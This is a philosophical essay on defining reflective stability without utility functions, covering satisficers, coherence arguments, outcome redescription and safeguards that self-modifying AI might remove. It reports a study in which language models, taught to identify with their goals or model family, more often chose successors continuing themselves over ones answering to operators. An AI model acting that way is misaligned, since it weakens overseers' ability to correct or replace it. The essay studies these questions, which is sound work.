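# Whether reflective stability can be defined without a utility function and still rule anything out

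## What reflective stability means and how to define it without a utility function

An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can choose its successor, it picks only successors that are like it in that respect. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software, and its successor is whatever acts after it. A retiring director chooses a successor by naming a replacement. A program with access to its own source code can do so by editing the code and handing over to the edited version. The theory treats a newly built system and a rewritten version of the agent the same way.

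The concept comes mostly from work on AI safety, because a safeguard against harm does little good if the system later removes it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent has no motive to remove such a safeguard. They say that properties preserved in this way "tile", like a pattern repeated across a floor. For systems built on language models, the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether goals and constraints persist when the mechanism that selects successors itself changes over many rounds.

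An agent's choice rule is the function from a set of options to what the agent picks, possibly at random. "Take whatever is first on the list" and "roll a die" are both choice rules. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of a car and a 90% chance of nothing. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. An agent with a utility function is called an expected utility maximiser. If a car counts for 100, a bicycle for 8 and nothing for 0, the ticket has an expected utility of 10, so the agent takes the ticket over the bicycle.

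### Approving a copy, and approving only copies

The usual definitions come from *Reflective stability*, a short reference entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building a successor like itself, though it may also approve of quite different ones. It is reflectively stable if it would build only successors like itself.

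Yudkowsky's example of an agent that is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable is the satisficer, which has a utility function but accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 might have three options: leaving a copy of itself in charge, with an expected utility of 6; building a maximiser, with 9; or idling, with 0. It rejects only idling. It is reflectively consistent because it approves the copy, but it is not reflectively stable because it also approves the maximiser.

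Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that the maximiser is worth more than the copy because it takes the best option by the satisficer's own utility function at every later decision, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less. The satisficer need not care about the extra 3. Its rule doesn't specify which acceptable option to take, and if rewriting itself is easy while the rest of its plan is complicated, the easiest way to reach the threshold may be to build a maximiser and leave the plan to it.

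Armstrong goes further than Yudkowsky. In a later post, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), he denies that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, because in some situations they would rather become maximisers than stay as they are. A reader of the 2011 post had described such a situation. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she turns those down, 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so if she stays one she expects 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she becomes a maximiser, she will hold out for the 10, so she expects 9, which meets her threshold.

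Another reader replied that a satisficer able to choose its whole strategy before the toss would not need to rewrite itself, because it could plan to refuse the 9 and then refuse it. That is right, but Sally is a different kind of satisficer, who decides afresh at each step. Yudkowsky and Armstrong disagree mostly about which situations count. In each situation, the satisficer approves a copy if and only if that copy clears the threshold.

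The standard example of a stable agent is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. It judges possible successors by how many paperclips it expects them to make, so it prefers one that cares about paperclips to one that cares about staples. The Arbital article *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* makes the same argument about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill because he foresees the murders and judges them by his current values.

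*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function. An agent that instead used whatever utility function it would have in the future could get the maximum score by adopting one that is easy to satisfy. As Arbital notes, an agent may also want to keep its preferences but not know how to improve itself without changing them.

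Some agents fail even the weaker test. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and Demski and colleagues point out that it recommends its own replacement in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will decline a smaller prize. The box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so a causal decision theorist takes both the box and the smaller prize. Before the prediction, the same agent does better by changing itself into one that will decline the smaller prize.

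A reflectively stable agent need not have good goals, since Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser are both stable. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title phrase for any feature that can take several values, each of which an agent would keep if it had it. Goals are the main case, and he thinks starting beliefs and some decision theories behave similarly. As a system gets smarter, it should fill gaps in its knowledge of physics, but it will not correct a bad goal that is reflectively stable.

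### Why leave utility out

The case for the paperclip maximiser relies on a utility function at every step to score the successors. Many agents may not have one. Some have gaps in their preferences. For example, a curator may prefer neither of two paintings, and still prefer neither when one comes with a small gift of money. Others follow rules, like a clerk who rejects any unsigned form whatever the consequences. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the introduction to a research project, describes AI systems built to bring the expected value of some quantity to a given target, without trying to push it higher.

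Armstrong's 2017 post gives a stranger example, an agent that wants its expected utility to fall between two bounds. Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receive whichever it picks as utility. It could take the larger number when both exceed one half, and otherwise pick at random. This rule averages 25/48 (Armstrong calculates 19/48, but the error doesn't affect his point), so it suits an agent with narrow bounds around that figure. Armstrong observes that the rule doesn't maximise any natural utility function. One can construct a utility function that any given policy maximises, but a function constructed afterwards to fit the policy explains nothing about the agent.

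An agent may also have no settled preferences. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post that proves the theorem in its title, considers an agent that picks an apple over bread, bread over chocolate, and chocolate over an apple. The textbook objection is the money pump: a trader can lead this agent round the circle, charging a little for one of the swaps, until it holds the apple it started with and less money. The post replies that nobody has shown that an agent must prefer having money to not having it, and that if the three items were cities, a traveller might gladly pay to keep going round. Such an agent may be called foolish, but it can exist, and we can ask whether it would choose a successor like itself. We can't ask this using a definition that starts from a utility function.

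### A general form

The same post supplies a way of posing it. A leader is retiring and must pick from a list of candidates, who will then face some situation that the leader cannot know in advance. The leader is stable if the candidate chosen would do in each situation what the leader would have done. As it stands this is too strict, because the list may hold no such candidate, so the post adds a condition: whenever there is at least one, the leader should pick one. Generalised a little, this gives the form that the rest of the discussion relies on:

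An agent is reflectively stable if it chooses a successor like itself in every situation in the test range where one is available.

Let *A* be the agent and *c* its choice rule, which picks a successor *c*(*M*) from a menu *M* of possible successors. Let the test range *T* be the set of menus that the stability claim covers, and let *s* ~ *A* mean "*s* is like *A*". Then *A* is stable if *c*(*M*) ~ *A* for every *M* in *T* that contains some *s* with *s* ~ *A*. If the rule is random, every successor it might pick from such a menu has to be like *A*.

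This definition does not mention utility. The satisficer with the threshold of 5 still fails it if "like it" means "also a satisficer", because a copy was available and the satisficer's rule allowed it to choose the maximiser instead. An agent does not fail if it has no suitable successor available, including when it lacks the skill to build a faithful one.

But the form determines whether an agent is reflectively stable only once someone has specified four settings: the sameness relation (what makes a successor count as like the agent), the test range, the strength of approval required, and the description of the agent.

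Whether an agent is stable depends on the sameness relation, which specifies what counts as a successor "like it". If a paperclip maximiser replaces itself with a faster program that also maximises paperclips, it is stable if "like it" means having the same aim, but unstable if it means having the same program text. The theorem post counts a successor as the same if it leads to the same lottery over outcomes in each situation, even if it takes a different action to get there. The agent itself does not determine which relation to use. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026), a mathematical treatment of when a later system continues an earlier one, takes the tracked features as stipulated. It warns that a coarse selection may merge things that differ, while a fine one may turn almost every modification into a loss or a split.

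In one experiment, changing what language models counted as "the same" changed the successor they said they would choose. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained separate versions of five language models on statements that "I" refers to the model's weights (its numerical parameters), the one running process, the family of related models, the goal, or the preferences. The statements expressed no wishes. The researchers then described a more capable successor from the same family and asked each version whether to train it as a continuation of itself, make it answer to the current model, or have it follow the human operator. Before the training, the models chose continuation 4% of the time. Versions taught that they were their family, goal or preferences chose it in 48%, 44% and 43% of answers. The figures were 11% and 10% for versions taught that they were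 their weights or their running process, neither of which a successor could carry. These were multiple-choice answers about an imagined case, so they are evidence only of what the models say they would choose.

The test range matters because almost any agent will change for a large enough bribe. If the paperclip maximiser could never make a billion paperclips itself, it will agree to become a staple maximiser in exchange for a billion paperclips. Demski and colleagues restrict the range for this reason. Their theorems assume that a decision problem is "fair", meaning roughly that it rewards and punishes agents only for what they do, not for how they think or which programming language they run in. They argue that no theorem of this kind is possible without some such assumption, since an environment could punish agents for staying the same. Sally's game show raises the same issue on a smaller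 scale, because satisficers look more consistent than they are if the range excludes it.

The same researchers require only weak approval. They say that one agent trusts another when it does not prefer to modify it, and they conclude that an agent "does not strictly prefer" to modify itself, which leaves it free to do so on a tie. The satisficer with the threshold of 5 passes this standard, because both the copy and the maximiser are acceptable to it and its rule ranks neither above the other. The general form is stricter, since it fails any agent that might take the maximiser while a copy is available. Yudkowsky's wording is stricter still. Read literally, it forbids an unlike successor even when no other kind is available.

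Whether an agent counts as reflectively stable can depend on how it is described. The satisficer accepts any option that reaches 5. It can also be described as an agent that gives each option one point for reaching 5 and none otherwise, and then maximises points. It makes the same choices under both descriptions, but under the second it is a maximiser. If "like it" means "maximises something", then by building a maximiser it has built an agent of its own kind, so it passes the test it failed under the first description. Armstrong and a reader discussed a closely related point at length in the comments on the 2011 post, and ended by agreeing that satisficers tend to become maximisers on one definition and are already maximisers on another.

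With this much freedom, someone who wants a particular agent to count as stable can usually find settings under which it does, and under some settings every agent counts as stable. A definition that every agent satisfies is vacuous, because knowing that an agent is stable in that sense doesn't help predict what it will build. Which settings exclude some agents?

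## How a weak definition comes to fit every agent

Some definitions of reflective stability exclude no agent. The best-known example comes from utility theory, where, whatever an agent does, one can construct a utility function that it maximises. The same construction makes any agent count as reflectively stable, and some versions of it don't use utility.

### A utility function for any behaviour

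A history is a complete record, in order, of what an agent has observed and done. A policy is a choice rule for a whole life: for each history the agent might have behind it, the policy gives the next act. Take any policy *P* and define a utility function *U* over complete histories:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every act in *h* is the one that *P* gives at that point, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

*U* depends only on whether the agent's acts match *P*, so an agent that follows *P* gets a history worth 1 however the world turns out. No history is worth more than 1, so the agent maximises expected utility. (If the policy is random, any act it might pick counts as a match.) The argument doesn't depend on what *P* is, so it applies equally to a chess player and to a machine that presses a button every Tuesday.

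Daniel Dewey used this construction in a 2011 draft of *Learning What to Value*, a paper on the design of very intelligent agents. Dewey's "O-maximisers" are agents that act to bring about histories with high utility. The 0-or-1 function makes every agent an O-maximiser, so the definition can't be used to show that O-maximisers all behave in some characteristic way, a result Dewey wrote would have been convenient.

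Readers disagreed about how much this proves. One compared Dewey's function to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. To calculate the function, you must first know what the agent does, so the agent can't use it to choose and an observer can't use it to predict. Another reader answered that a maximiser of this function still exists and behaves exactly as the agent would in the same surroundings. The first replied that such a maximiser would have to run a copy of the agent, label the result 1, and do what the copy did. The construction does prove that a matching utility function exists, but writing it down requires already having the agent's policy.

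In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) uses the construction to argue against a common argument about AI. According to that argument, an agent that departs from expected utility theory is following a strategy that some other strategy beats. A very intelligent agent would notice this and stop, so it will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah agrees that it will look like one but calls this "a vacuous constraint", because every agent looks like one. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of acts. All three maximise some utility function, but none seems to have a goal.

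Shah's version of the function gives the agent one point for each act that matches the policy. Someone who had helped write an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that this can reward deviating from the policy. Suppose the policy leads to a shutdown after three steps, for a total of 3 points. If one wrong act at the third step would let the agent run for ten steps in total, it could deviate once, return to the policy and collect 9 points. Giving no points after the first mismatch fixes this, and the all-or-nothing function above has that rule built in. Shah had assumed an agent that runs forever, for which either version works.

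None of this refutes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, on which such arguments often rely. They proved that an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it maximised expected utility. As Shah explains, most of the axioms concern probabilities. If every act leads to a known history, the axioms require only that the agent's preferences not be circular, and an observer who watches the agent live through one history can always rank that history first. An even simpler utility function gives every outcome the same number, so all options tie for best and any choice counts as maximising.

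### The agent that switches at noon

An agent that makes paperclips until noon and then rewrites itself to make staples seems a clear case of aims that are not reflectively stable.

Suppose we call an agent stable if there is some utility function that both it and the successor it chooses maximise. This definition is close to the usual argument about the paperclip maximiser, without the mention of paperclips. Let *U* be 1 for the history in which the agent makes paperclips all morning, rewrites itself at noon and makes staples all afternoon, and 0 for every other history.

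In the morning, making paperclips maximises *U*. At noon the agent can either leave a copy that keeps making paperclips, which leads to a history worth 0, or become a staple maker, which leads to a history worth 1. If it judges both options by its current utility function, as Everitt and colleagues say a safe self-modifying agent must, it becomes the staple maker. In the afternoon, making staples maximises *U*, so the staple maker maximises *U* too. The rewrite therefore counts as preserving the agent's utility function, and the agent meets the definition.

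An agent that switched to thumbtacks would also satisfy the definition, with a different *U*, and so would one that switched at three o'clock or never switched. Learning at eleven that the agent will preserve its utility function therefore doesn't tell a bystander what it will be making at one.

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, makes the same complaint about the twitching robot. Fernandez says that explaining its twitches by a function that gives 1 to whatever they cause is like explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it, because either explanation would fit anything that happened.

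### The same result without utility

Taking the word "utility" out of the definition doesn't cure this, because any of the four settings can be loosened until everyone gets in.

The sameness relation can be so coarse that all successors match. If a successor counts as like a clerk whenever it reaches a decision on every form, then a clerk who rejects all unsigned forms can hand over to one who approves everything, or to one who tosses a coin, and still count as stable. A relation can have this effect even if it sounds specific. For example, "such that staples come out in the afternoon" is true both of the agent that switches at noon and of its successor. One can also define a successor as like the agent if the agent would choose it, which makes every choice count as stable.

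Even with a sensible sameness relation, a definition can still fit every agent if the test range lacks real rivals. If a retiring director's shortlist holds three people, all trained to decide exactly as the director does, the director will appoint a like-minded successor even by drawing lots. The director also passes, regardless of whom they appoint, if no shortlist in the test range holds a like-minded candidate, because the general form then has nothing to check.

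Weak approval lets in agents that have no preferences. Suppose an agent picks its successor by rolling a die over six candidates, one of which is a copy of itself. It doesn't prefer any candidate to another, so it meets the weak standard that Demski and colleagues use, even though it replaces itself with something different five times in six. This standard still excludes the causal decision theorist before Newcomb's problem, who prefers to change. But if approval means only that the agent permits a copy in at least one circumstance, every agent qualifies, because a choice rule has to pick something and will pick the copy when there is no other option.

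The description of the agent is perhaps the easiest setting to overlook. A programmer could build the agent that switches at noon in two ways. One program makes paperclips and, at noon, overwrites its own file with a program for making staples. The other contains both sets of instructions and checks the clock to choose between them, so its text never changes. Under a definition based on changes to the text, only the second program is stable, although both produce the same things at the same times. More generally, if an agent's description covers everything it will ever turn into, nothing it turns into counts as a change.

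### Where the fault lies

What these cases share is the phrase "for some": the agent and its successor are alike for some utility function, in some respect or under some description. Logicians call such a phrase a quantifier. Compare two claims about an agent *A*:

- There is some respect *R* such that *A* chooses only successors that are like it in *R*.
- *A* chooses only successors that are like it in the number of paperclips they would make.

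The first is true of every agent, because whoever checks it may look for *R* after seeing what the agent does. A forecast that some number will win the lottery is right every week for the same reason. The agent that switches at noon fails the second if it leaves a staple maker that will make no paperclips in the afternoon when it could have left a copy that would make a thousand.

The first remedy is to fix beforehand the respect in which the agent must be stable. This prevents anyone from choosing it afterwards to fit the result, but it solves only part of the problem. Someone who knows the agent's plans can still name a tailor-made function in advance, and "reaches a decision on every form" is no more demanding for having been named early. The test range, the standard of approval and the description of the agent also remain open. Choosing one respect over another requires some reason other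 than the wish to get a certain verdict.

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that whether behaviour is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has, not on whether an observer can make it look coherent. On this view, if the agent that switches at noon really wants paperclips, it acts against its own aim when it switches, whatever function anyone else writes down for it. Shah allows something similar for an agent that contains an explicitly represented utility function. Such a function must be fairly simple, and Shah expects it would usually produce goal-directed behaviour. But looking inside the agent works only if it has preferences that someone could find, and Shah doubts that the twitching robot has any.

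On Fernandez's account, by contrast, a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as maximising some particular utility function. "Best" can mean least laborious. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but you would usually do better to ask what you would play if you wanted to win. "Best" can also mean shortest. A program that predicts the twitching robot need only print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the whole world, works out what each possible twitch would cause and gives 1 to the actual consequences would be much longer and no more accurate. So using the tailor-made function is not the best way to predict the robot, even though the function fits perfectly.

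This standard does exclude things, but its verdict depends partly on who applies it. Shah replied that it is too broad to show which systems are dangerous, since many people without technical training can best model a laptop as pursuing some goal. The measure based on program length depends less on the observer. Lengths differ between programming languages, but, as Fernandez notes, never by more than a fixed constant. Another reader objected that, in practice, one must already have worked out much of what a system does to tell whether the maximiser model predicts it best.

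*Agents and Devices* (2018) quantifies this kind of comparison. The usual calculation starts from a utility function and an environment and finds the best acts. The paper instead starts from the acts and calculates how probable it is that the agent is following a given utility function. It assumes that the agent takes a best act most of the time and departs from this with some small probability, so the likelihood of the observed acts can be computed for each candidate function. The method then combines the candidates in a weighted mixture, so no single function gets credit merely for fitting the acts.

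How well a mixture of utility functions predicts an agent's choices depends on the weights, which someone has to choose. Suppose an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and each has its own tailor-made utility function. If these functions share the weight equally, the one that fits gets less than a millionth of it. That is also the probability of producing the sequence by tossing a coin, so the mixture predicts no better than a coin. If we instead start with ten plausible goals, weight them equally, and find that one of them implies all 20 choices, the mixture gave the sequence a probability of at least one tenth, about 100,000 times as high.

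### What the agent would have done

More information about the agent also helps. A reader commenting on Shah's post objected that the claim that all behaviour can be rationalised works less well once we specify a system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that do not arise. The reader said we can often specify this quite well in practice. Shah agreed that the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is not vacuous when counterfactual behaviour is included.

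Shah did not think this changed the main conclusion, which was about the abstract argument that we can infer danger just from knowing that a system is intelligent. Someone who knows only that doesn't know what the system would do in other situations. The two ended close to agreement, since both thought the theorems can support substantial conclusions about a particular system with particular resources, such as a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah thought the necessary assumptions would often be easy to supply.

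Counterfactual behaviour has this effect because it allows choices to conflict. Take the agent that picks an apple over bread, bread over chocolate, and chocolate over an apple. Someone who sees only the first choice can explain it by giving the apple a higher number than the bread. Someone who knows all three, and knows that the agent is not indifferent, needs numbers with

*u*(apple) > *u*(bread) > *u*(chocolate) > *u*(apple),

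and there are none. But this works only if the apple in the first choice counts as the same outcome as the apple in the third. If "an apple when I could have had bread" and "an apple when I could have had chocolate" may have different numbers, the conflict disappears, so it matters how finely outcomes may be told apart. Shah's construction assumes access to the agent's entire policy, counterfactual acts included, and still goes through, because no outcome ever turns up in two different situations.

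The test range adds the same kind of information to a claim about stability. Suppose we let the agent that switches at noon choose between a paperclip maker and a staple maker at 11:00, and again at 12:01. If it would pick the paperclip maker the first time and the staple maker the second, no single ranking of the two explains both picks, unless we count the time as part of each option. We could not have learned this from a record of one day on which it got the offer only once.

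### Whether training removes the odd cases

In a later exchange under Shah's post, a reader protested that the objection misses how the original argument works. The reader granted that the victim of a money pump can be said to prefer histories full of circular trades, but argued that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Where the score depends on later outcomes, strategies that run in circles do badly, so training would remove such preferences. The reader thought the same was true of living things, which mostly behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires.

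Another reader answered that the argument must first show that the agent cares about outcomes, and then show what follows if it does. Training may well supply the first part, the reader added, especially now that developers train AI systems on whether their results are right. But that is a premise about what training selects, and it does not follow from the theorems. Anyone who leaves it out assumes, without giving a reason, that strange preferences are absent.

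I think the reply is right about the logic, but the protest may still be right about most systems people will build. Shah similarly "wholeheartedly" agrees in the original post that nobody would build an intelligent agent that ignores what it knows and just twitches, but says that this is a fact about people. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced systems need not satisfy the axioms, though they will probably be under some pressure to become more coherent.

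How much the premise excludes depends on what the training covers. Suppose developers train the agent that switches at noon, scoring it by the number of paperclips it has made by the end of the day. Switching loses it the whole afternoon's output, so training will tend to remove the switch. But if every training session ends at eleven, an agent with the switch scores the same as one without it, so training favours neither. A training record is therefore good evidence about an agent's choices in situations like those it met in training, and weaker evidence about which successor it would choose if it never had to choose one in training.

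Physical limits exclude some agents too. A reader of Shah's post argued that nobody could build an agent with an arbitrary act for each history, because the table of acts would be larger than the universe. Even an agent that receives only one of two signals every second has 2^600 possible histories after ten minutes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shah answered that a robot can twitch at random without any table. So physical limits rule out most conceivable policies but still allow some aimless ones.

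### A definition that no agent satisfies

A definition can also be too strict to be useful. Suppose a successor counts as like the agent only if it has the same program, memories and internal state. A successor that remembers the handover differs from the agent before the handover. Under Yudkowsky's wording, every agent that builds such a successor then fails the definition, including Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser.

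Under the general form, every agent passes if every available successor remembers the handover, because no successor is then ever like the agent and there is nothing to check. A single sameness relation therefore makes all agents unstable under one definition and stable under the other, and we don't learn from either result what any of them will build.

An unlimited test range is nearly as bad. It includes every conceivable bribe, so almost any agent that cares about results fails, though an agent that never changes would pass. A useful definition should fail the agent that switches at noon and pass an ordinary paperclip maximiser, however the two are described.

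## Requiring the same verdict under every fair description

A verdict on an agent's stability is representation-independent if it stays the same under every admissible description of the agent and its options. The verdict on the satisficer with the threshold of 5 was not representation-independent, because the agent failed when described as a satisficer and passed when described as a maximiser of points.

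A redescription *r* translates the agent *A* into *r*(*A*), each possible successor *s* into *r*(*s*), and each menu *M* into *r*(*M*). If *A* picks *s* from *M*, then *r*(*A*) picks *r*(*s*) from *r*(*M*). Let *R* be the set of admissible redescriptions. The verdict is representation-independent if, for every *r* in *R*, *r*(*A*) is stable exactly when *A* is.

Under the general form, this holds whenever the sameness relation survives translation:

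*s* ~ *A* if and only if *r*(*s*) ~ *r*(*A*).

A menu then contains a successor like *A* exactly when the translated menu contains one like *r*(*A*), and *A* picks a successor like itself exactly when *r*(*A*) does. So *A* passes on every menu in the test range exactly when *r*(*A*) passes on every translated menu. The satisficer's verdict changed because the move from a threshold to points changed which agents count as the same kind. The maximiser counted as a different kind of agent from the satisficer before the move and as the same kind after it.

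### Changes of description that should make no difference

Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, changes none of its choices. In the raffle, a ticket with a 10% chance of a car worth 100 beat a bicycle worth 8. If we double every utility and add 3, the car is worth 203, the bicycle 19 and winning nothing 3. The ticket is then worth 23, which still beats the bicycle. A successor that stores the new numbers has the same preferences as its predecessor, but a sameness relation that compares the numbers themselves would wrongly treat the two as different.

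Taking square roots of the utilities, unlike changing their units, produces a different agent, even though the car still outranks the bicycle. The ticket is then worth 1 and the bicycle about 2.8, so an agent with those utilities takes the bicycle. The translation must also cover the whole agent. If someone doubles a satisficer's utilities but leaves its threshold at 5, an option that used to be worth 3 is now worth 6 and clears the threshold.

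Renaming or reordering the options usually makes no difference either. A paperclip maximiser that would leave a copy in charge should count as stable whether the copy comes first or last on the list of candidates. But some agents respond to names and positions. Shah's agent that always takes the action starting with the letter "A" will do something else if "advance" becomes "go forward" on the screen it reads, because its situation has changed. If the wording changes only in an observer's notes, the agent still advances, and the notes must describe its rule in the new words. Similarly, rewording a language model's prompt changes the model's input, not just our description of it.

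Describing one agent as several is less innocent. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, mentions a person who judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever is better on at least two. Suppose the options are *A*, *B* and *C*, and the criteria rank them as follows:

- pay: *A*, then *B*, then *C*
- prestige: *B*, then *C*, then *A*
- location: *C*, then *A*, then *B*

*A* beats *B* on pay and location, *B* beats *C* on pay and prestige, and *C* beats *A* on prestige and location. A person who prefers whichever option wins on two of the three criteria has circular preferences, and so no utility function over the options, when described as one agent. The same person can also be described as a committee of three subagents, one for each criterion, and each subagent has a consistent ranking.

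Now suppose the agent is a program that rewrites itself so that the pay subagent gets prestige's old ranking, prestige gets location's, and location gets pay's. Every subagent now has a different ranking, but the majority for each pair of options is the same, so the program chooses as before. Anyone who claims the agent is stable therefore has to specify whether they mean the program or the subagents.

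One can also describe a program by its text or by its behaviour, meaning what it outputs for each input. The two programs for the switch at noon had different texts but the same behaviour, so anyone who treats text and behaviour as interchangeable descriptions must give up every sameness relation that depends on the text. Giving these up can be a loss, because observers see a program's behaviour on only some inputs, and its text may show what it would do on the others.

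### When two outcomes count as the same

A redescription that splits an outcome according to how it came about is harder to judge. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. In a money pump, the agent swaps an apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple, which leaves it with an apple again but three pennies poorer.

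As with the apple, bread and chocolate, the circle disappears if the apple counts as two outcomes, depending on what the agent turned down for it. The preferences become

apple (instead of a banana) > banana > cherry > apple (instead of a cherry).

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows that the same step works for any such circle, whatever the options are.

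Losing three pennies doesn't prove that the agent ended up worse off. In his money-pump arguments, Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If this agent cares about what it turned down, it paid three pennies to move from its worst outcome, keeping the first apple when it could have had a cherry, to its best, having an apple that it chose over a banana.

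Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because no two choices offer exactly the same things. The second banana comes later than the first. If any difference is enough to tell outcomes apart, no behaviour is inconsistent. The tailor-made utility function also relies on being free to tell outcomes apart by any difference.

Yet splitting one outcome into two sometimes seems right. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts an example by Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple and, out of politeness, a small apple over a big one. These choices form a cycle, but they make sense once we count taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one as a separate outcome. Sen (1993), in *Internal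 Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, the philosopher John Broome (1993) used the problem against a view that goes back to David Hume. Broome's moderate Humean thinks that no preference is irrational on its own but that some combinations are, such as circular ones. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. He can remove the circle by counting staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on whether the alternative was Rome or mountaineering. But if everyone may split outcomes at will, they can remove any circle this way,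 and the ban on circular preferences rules nothing out.

Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In another version, Maurice may list them separately but must be indifferent between them unless they differ in this way. By this standard, the agent with the fruit has circular preferences unless turning down a banana rather than a cherry gives it a reason to value the apple differently.

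Someone has to decide which differences justify a preference, because consistency alone cannot settle that. Broome accepts this and concludes that a moderate Humean must either drop the constraints on combinations or stop being a Humean. Broome's readers disagree about Maurice. Filipović thinks Broome allows staying at home to count as two outcomes if it really is cowardly, whereas Mamou takes Broome's principle to imply that the two ways of staying at home are one outcome.

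Filipović then changes the story so that Maurice will watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. It is unclear whether feeling silly justifies the split. If it does, it is hard to exclude Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen shares, and likes it when the alternative is Renault shares. Filipović argues that Broome's theory would need a list of rationally allowed feelings to distinguish Maurice from Herb.

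Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, hopes to keep the Humean view. As Filipović explains the proposal, it tests Maurice on comparisons he could never face. Maurice prefers home-instead-of-Rome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he should also prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that last choice, because if the alternative to staying home is mountaineering, it is no longer Rome. But he can imagine the choice, and if his imagined preferences are intransitive, he is inconsistent.

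Filipović objects that Herb could have all the imagined preferences that the test requires. Mamou objects that someone with Maurice's choices but different reasons could fail it. Mamou's example is Mauricette, who loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no particular reason to prefer home-instead-of-Rome to the mountains, yet her choices seem as sensible as Maurice's. Using the test to support a claim about stability raises a further problem, because no actual choice can reveal an imagined preference, so an observer who has only the agent's behaviour can't apply the test.

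Broome needed a general theory of which preferences are rational, but someone making a claim about stability only has to specify which differences matter for their own question. The agent that switches from paperclips to staples at noon has abandoned its aim if its owner values a paperclip made at one o'clock as much as one made at eleven, because the time then gives no reason to count them as different outcomes. If the owner has orders for paperclips in the morning and staples in the afternoon, the time does matter, and the same behaviour serves a single aim. The verdict still depends on someone's values, but they can state them before seeing what the agent does. Filipović similarly suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as the ban on circles hold only in some domains.

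### Why not every redescription can count

We might try to avoid these judgements by demanding the same verdict under every possible redescription. But this makes the definition empty again.

Let a "staclip" be a paperclip if made before noon and a staple if made after, and let a "paple" be a staple if made before noon and a paperclip if made after. Anyone can translate between these words and the ordinary ones without losing information. In the new words, the agent that switches at noon makes staclips all day, and the successor it builds at noon goes on making them. The steady paperclip maker makes staclips in the morning and paples in the afternoon. The steady agent now looks like the one that switches, and vice versa. If the verdict must be the same under both descriptions, both agents pass or both fail.

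The same method works on any two agents that never choose at random and always face the same number of options as each other. We can turn one agent's choices into the other's by relabelling the options differently at different points. So if the verdict doesn't change under any relabelling, either all such agents are stable or none is.

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, the computer scientists Halpern and Koller proved a comparable result about inference rather than stability. Their theorems concern procedures that use partial information about some probabilities to draw conclusions about others. One such procedure, maximum entropy, picks the most evenly spread distribution that fits the information.

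Suppose we know nothing about an object and want the probability that it is colourful. If "colourful" is the only word in the language, maximum entropy gives 1/2. If the language instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", each of which may or may not apply, at least one colour applies in seven of the eight combinations, so the probability of "red, blue or green" is 7/8. The probability has changed although we have learned nothing about the object.

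Information about frequencies can cause the same trouble. Suppose half of all birds fly. If the basic words are "bird" and "fly", there are four combinations, and the even distribution over them fits what we know, so the probability that something is a bird is 1/2. If the basic words are "bird" and "flying bird", only three combinations are possible, because every flying bird is a bird. The even distribution over those three also fits what we know, but it makes the probability 2/3.

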